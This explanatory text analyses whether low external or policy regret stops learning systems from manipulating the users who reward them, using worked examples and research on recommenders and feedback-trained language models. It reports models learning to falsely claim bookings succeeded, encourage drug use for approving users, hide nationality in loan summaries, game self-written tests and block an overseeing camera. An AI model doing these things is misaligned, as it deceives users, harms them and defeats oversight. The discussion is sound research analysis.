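When people supply the rewards, they may react to a learner by forming new habits, tastes or opinions. Low external regret does not guarantee that the learner has no reason to influence its users, low policy regret does not mean that it will manipulate them, and neither guarantees that users are getting what they want. Each of these inferences depends on premises that often fail.

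### Low external regret and the reason to influence

External regret compares actions on the history that actually occurred. If a service changes a user so that later rewards rise, the comparator gets the higher rewards too, so the service's external regret doesn't improve. A learner that minimizes external regret would then gain nothing by influencing the user.

But some kinds of influence do lower external regret. Suppose a service shows a user an article on each of 1,000 days and earns 0.6 a day, when a puzzle would have earned 0.7. Its external regret is 100. If the articles also put the user off puzzles, so that a puzzle would earn only 0.5, the service still earns 600 in total but its external regret is zero. Arora and colleagues called this kind of influence cheating.

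Hedge doesn't search for such opportunities, but other methods might find them. A company that ran many versions of a service and kept those with the lowest external regret could end up with versions that put users off the alternatives, even if nobody intended it.

An algorithm can also change people without gaining from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob rates exposure at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. If both rate doing nothing at 0, then on the usual scale from 0 to 1, exposure is worth 0 to ordinary Bob and 1 to Bob the conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 to both.

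Always exposing Bob and never exposing him both have zero external regret, as with the two items in the habit example. Which one Hedge settles on depends largely on chance. Exposing Bob has a higher reward than not exposing him if the system exposed him in the previous round, and a lower reward if it didn't, so a chance run of early exposures makes further exposure more likely. We calculate that in about 45% of 1,000-round runs, Hedge ends up exposing Bob in nearly every round.

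In the bait example, low external regret even requires influence, because a service can achieve it only by showing bait in nearly every round.

Hedge won't give up reward now to change a user and earn more later, which is why it usually abandons the habit-forming item. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, caution that removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them incidentally. Removing that incentive also doesn't give the learner a reason to preserve those preferences.

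### Low policy regret and manipulation

Policy regret calculates the comparator's total reward as if users had reacted to the comparator's actions. If changing users increases reward, a comparator that changes them gets a higher total, and the learner may have to change them too to keep its policy regret low.

This reasoning is correct in Bob's case. Always exposing him earns 999 over 1,000 rounds, and never exposing him earns 500. A round of doing nothing earns 0.5 and no round earns more than 1, so a learner that does nothing in n rounds has a policy regret of at least 0.5n − 1. To keep its policy regret below 0.01 a round, it must expose Bob in at least 978 of the 1,000 rounds.

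Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where one action permanently replaces the original function with the other. If some policy earns a higher long-run average after the change than any policy can earn without it, then over a long enough period, every policy that maximizes total reward makes the change. For example, suppose the change takes 50 rounds without reward and then raises the reward per round from 0.6 to 0.65. A learner that makes the change at the start makes up the lost reward by round 650, and over a million rounds it earns about 50,000 more than one that leaves the person alone.

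This gap counts as policy regret only if the comparator class includes a policy that makes the change and the change increases total reward. In the bait example it doesn't, because bait loses more reward in the next round than it gains in the current one. A service that keeps its policy regret below 0.01 a round can show at most 34 bait items in 1,000 rounds, which protects the user's attention. In this example, a service with low external regret uses that attention up.

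The usual comparator, one repeated action, excludes many manipulative strategies. Suppose a review site would earn the most by publishing honest reviews for 500 days to win readers' trust, and paid-for reviews after that. No single repeated action does this, so the site can have zero policy regret without deceiving anyone. If the comparator class also includes sequences with one switch, the site must earn at least as much as the deceptive strategy would to have zero policy regret. Enlarging the class can therefore add manipulative comparators. Brown and Agarwal's recommender for users with scale-bounded preferences, for instance, must gradually change users' tastes to match some of its comparators.

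If we left harmful policies out of the comparator class, the learner would not need to match them, but policy regret would not penalize it for adopting them. If doing nothing were the only comparator in Bob's case, always exposing him would give a policy regret of −499, which looks like excellent performance.

### Whether low regret means that users are well served

The argument for using regret to judge how well a learner serves its users is that users reward what is good for them, so a learner that earns nearly as much reward as the best alternative must be nearly as good for them. Even when the rewards are accurate, external regret wrongly ranks always showing bait above always showing plain items. Policy regret avoids that mistake, but it still counts each reward as an accurate measure of what is good for the user, even when the learner has changed the user who gives it.

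Bob's total over 1,000 rounds depends on which Bob does the rating:

| Who rates each round | Never exposing Bob | Always exposing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the time | 500 | 999 |
| Ordinary Bob | 500 | 0 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 500 | 1,000 |

Policy regret uses the ratings Bob gives at the time, so the learner's regret is 499 if it never exposes him and 0 if it always does. If ordinary Bob rated every round, these figures would be 0 and 500.

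Carroll and colleagues index the reward function by θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The learner's actions can change θ. When a learner and its comparator lead to different values of θ, policy regret subtracts the ratings of one version of the person from those of another, who may value different things. The difference measures how well the learner serves Bob only if a point means the same to both versions of him.

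Using the person's initial preferences throughout doesn't solve the problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that maximizes reward according to his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every round at −10. And if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the system will keep him one.

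Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including current, initial and final preferences and those the person would have had without the system. They find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective requires every version of the person who could arise to find the system at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this requirement.

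We can't tell from reward figures whether a change was legitimate. Suppose a pupil dislikes piano practice but comes to love it, and the pupil's ratings match Bob's. Many people would call this education, even though the mathematics is the same as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their examples, and note that beneficial influence can be the main purpose of a tutoring or therapy system.

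*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and over the whole period. It measures the shift by comparing the preferences expected under the system's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. Like policy regret, this uses a counterfactual, but it measures changes in the person directly instead of the reward they give. Applying it requires choosing the baseline and finding a way to measure preferences. A limit based only on the size of the shift would restrict beneficial influences, such as piano lessons, as much as harmful ones, such as conspiracy theories.

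### Exploration as exposure

Under bandit feedback, a learner can't find out how a changed person would rate an action without changing someone. Mini-batching changes people systematically. In Bob's case, a block of τ exposures after a block of doing nothing has an average reward of (τ − 1)/τ, which exceeds 0.5 when τ is at least 3. Arora and colleagues' formula gives blocks of 47 rounds for two actions and a million rounds. EXP3 then learns that a block of exposures averages about 0.98, but Bob is a conspiracy theorist for 46 of those 47 rounds.

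If the person returns to normal within a fixed number of rounds, mini-batching still guarantees low policy regret. But that guarantee doesn't cover distress or false beliefs that don't reduce the reward.

If the change lasts, the guarantee fails and longer blocks can increase policy regret. Suppose a plain item earns 0.6 and a sensational one earns 0.5, but after 40 sensational items in a row the user permanently loses interest, and every later item earns 0.2. Ordinary EXP3 starts by choosing each item about half of the time and then favours the plain one, so it is very unlikely ever to show 40 sensational items in a row. Its expected policy regret over a million rounds is at most about 1,700. With blocks of 47 rounds, EXP3 shows 40 in a row the first time it draws the sensational item, which will probably happen within a few blocks. It then earns about 400,000 less over the million rounds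 than a service that shows only plain items.

A learner can't rule this out by testing first, since 39 sensational items in a row do no lasting harm. If an effect persists after 100 rounds, the learner also can't tell whether it will end after 1,000.

Evidence from social media suggests that some changes in people outlast their exposure to the algorithm that caused them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) puts the number of participants at nearly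 5,000 and reports that switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off.

This asymmetry may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. A comparison that starts after years of exposure can miss its effects. However, the X experiment covers only one platform at one time, and it found no detectable effect on users' party identification.

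Other changes may wear off only if the user acts. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose opinion drifts towards the content a service recommends. If the user gradually uses the service less, the opinion returns to where it started. A user who keeps using it as before may stay changed, so a fixed memory limit would describe this user poorly.

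A change can also persist in the system after the person has stopped reacting. A recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a topic rarely shows that topic, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains how a temporary campaign can supply that data. The recommender learns from the user's responses and continues to show the topic after the campaign ends. For a learner that runs such campaigns, the environment includes this recommender as well as the user, and mini-batching can work as intended only if the effects of past campaigns fade from both.

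### Short-sighted and far-sighted training

Researchers have tested, mostly in simulations, whether learning systems change people to get more reward. They trained these systems to maximize reward over one step or many, not to minimize either kind of regret. Training over one step resembles external regret because it ignores how the current action affects later rewards, while training over many steps resembles policy regret because it counts those effects.

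The guarantees don't carry over with the analogy. Low regret means the learner did nearly as well as the best of a set of comparators, while maximizing reward is an aim that training may not achieve. Simulated training can also start each episode with a new user, so a disastrous first action affects only one episode. Policy regret is measured over all rounds with the same user, so it includes the loss in every later round.

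A longer horizon can lead to more influence or less. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects: it makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to increase reward, and reveals its delayed drawbacks. Exposing Bob is worthwhile only over three or more rounds, so a shorter horizon protects him. But their clickbait example resembles the bait example, because clickbait is best over one round and harmful over several. They report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

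In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether short-sighted learners stay short-sighted. Their learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 0 | 0.5 |
| After defecting | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 in the current round and loses 1 in the next. Defection therefore has lower external regret and cooperation has lower policy regret, as in the game against tit-for-tat. The researchers wanted the learner to ignore later rewards and defect, so they counted cooperation as a failure.

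A simple short-sighted algorithm passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that cooperated tended to score higher and so to survive. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, because selection between them had brought back the incentive that short-sighted training was supposed to remove.

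Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, sometimes failed without any such selection. It counted only the immediate reward and moved at random in a tenth of the rounds, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly received −0.5 for defecting after a defection and 0 for cooperating after cooperation, which hid the advantage of defecting.

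To prevent such failures, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner received the later benefits of its actions. This largely worked in the simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender, in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected which users stayed. In 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and changed the users more than those with ordinary training. Users changed under ordinary training too, because the researchers had designed the simulation so that recommendations affected users.

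Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how changes in users' preferences affect the value of recommendations. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the recommendations would satisfy more easily. A short-sighted and a far-sighted recommender each served 1,000 of these users for ten steps. A third, also far-sighted, had a modified objective that gave equal weight to three ratings of the items users chose: by their current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

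| Average total value, as rated by | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender was 31% better than the short-sighted one when judged by users' current preferences, but worse by both of the other standards. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. With the modified objective, the far-sighted recommender got somewhat less current engagement but kept users much closer to their initial preferences.

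Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which far-sighted training would lead a recommender to act on its incentive to change users, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. Their figures also depend on treating users' initial preferences, or the preferences users would develop under random recommendations, as safe standards.

### Language models trained on user feedback

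Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training over only one or two steps could produce much more harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each iteration, they collected conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and trained the model to produce more of what users liked. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations:

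- In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- The model learned to push undecided users towards harmful actions, because those who went ahead gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.
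- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The therapy conversations had only one reply, so the model could not gain better ratings later by changing the user. Its training rewarded the user's immediate approval. Short-sighted training offers no protection when the immediate reward is misleading. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce much more harm, so the study provides little evidence about long horizons.

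The harm could also be confined to a small group. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and past, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Even if each user's welfare were measured accurately, a fall from 1 to 0 for 2% of users would lower the average over all users by only 0.02.

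The remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful encouragement in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. When another language model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

Evidence from real users is less clear-cut. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with language models for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted, but well below average when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had been distorted. So positive ratings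 do not reliably show that a conversation was good for the user, although some users seem to give lower ratings once harm has occurred. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

Researchers still disagree about how much of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, comes from feedback training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy often grows during training on human preferences, and proposes a mechanism by which flaws in the feedback lead models to put agreement ahead of accuracy. It cites a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed unwanted changes in a model's behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals.

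*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether feedback training causes sycophancy. One analysis of human preference data found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But an earlier study had found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, though not in OpenAI's models. If the tendency exists before feedback training, changing the feedback objective may not be enough to remove it.

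### Short-sighted training with an overseer's approval

A short-sighted system can still take the future into account if someone else makes the forecast. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only the reward from its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later.

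In the bait example, an overseer who expects each bait item to lower the next round's reward by 0.4 could subtract 0.4 from the bait's reward. After a plain item, bait would earn 0.3 and another plain item 0.6, so Hedge would settle on the plain item. Any deduction above 0.1 would have the same effect, so the forecast doesn't need to be precise.

The overseer can also object to a change that would increase reward. To stop the system from exposing Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the overseer must deduct more than 0.5 from the reward for exposure. Giving no credit for his future enjoyment isn't enough, because Hedge can convert him by chance. The deduction reflects a judgment about which changes in Bob are acceptable, which neither definition of regret includes.

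Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

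In another setting, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly in the data, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

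The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Agents learned to do this under ordinary training with a long enough horizon, but not under MONA.

These benefits depend on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it continued from each summary. The summarizing model then learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the problem returned. A recommender's overseer could likewise restore the incentive to change users by approving whatever had increased engagement in the past. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera setting and adds a version in which two trained models calculate approval, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating.

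A system trained with MONA follows its overseer's forecasts, so it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and think it is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't help when a single action earns an undeserved reward. A therapy model that gets an immediate thumbs-up for encouraging a user to take drugs would still learn to do so, unless the overseer recognized the harm and deducted enough to outweigh the user's approval.
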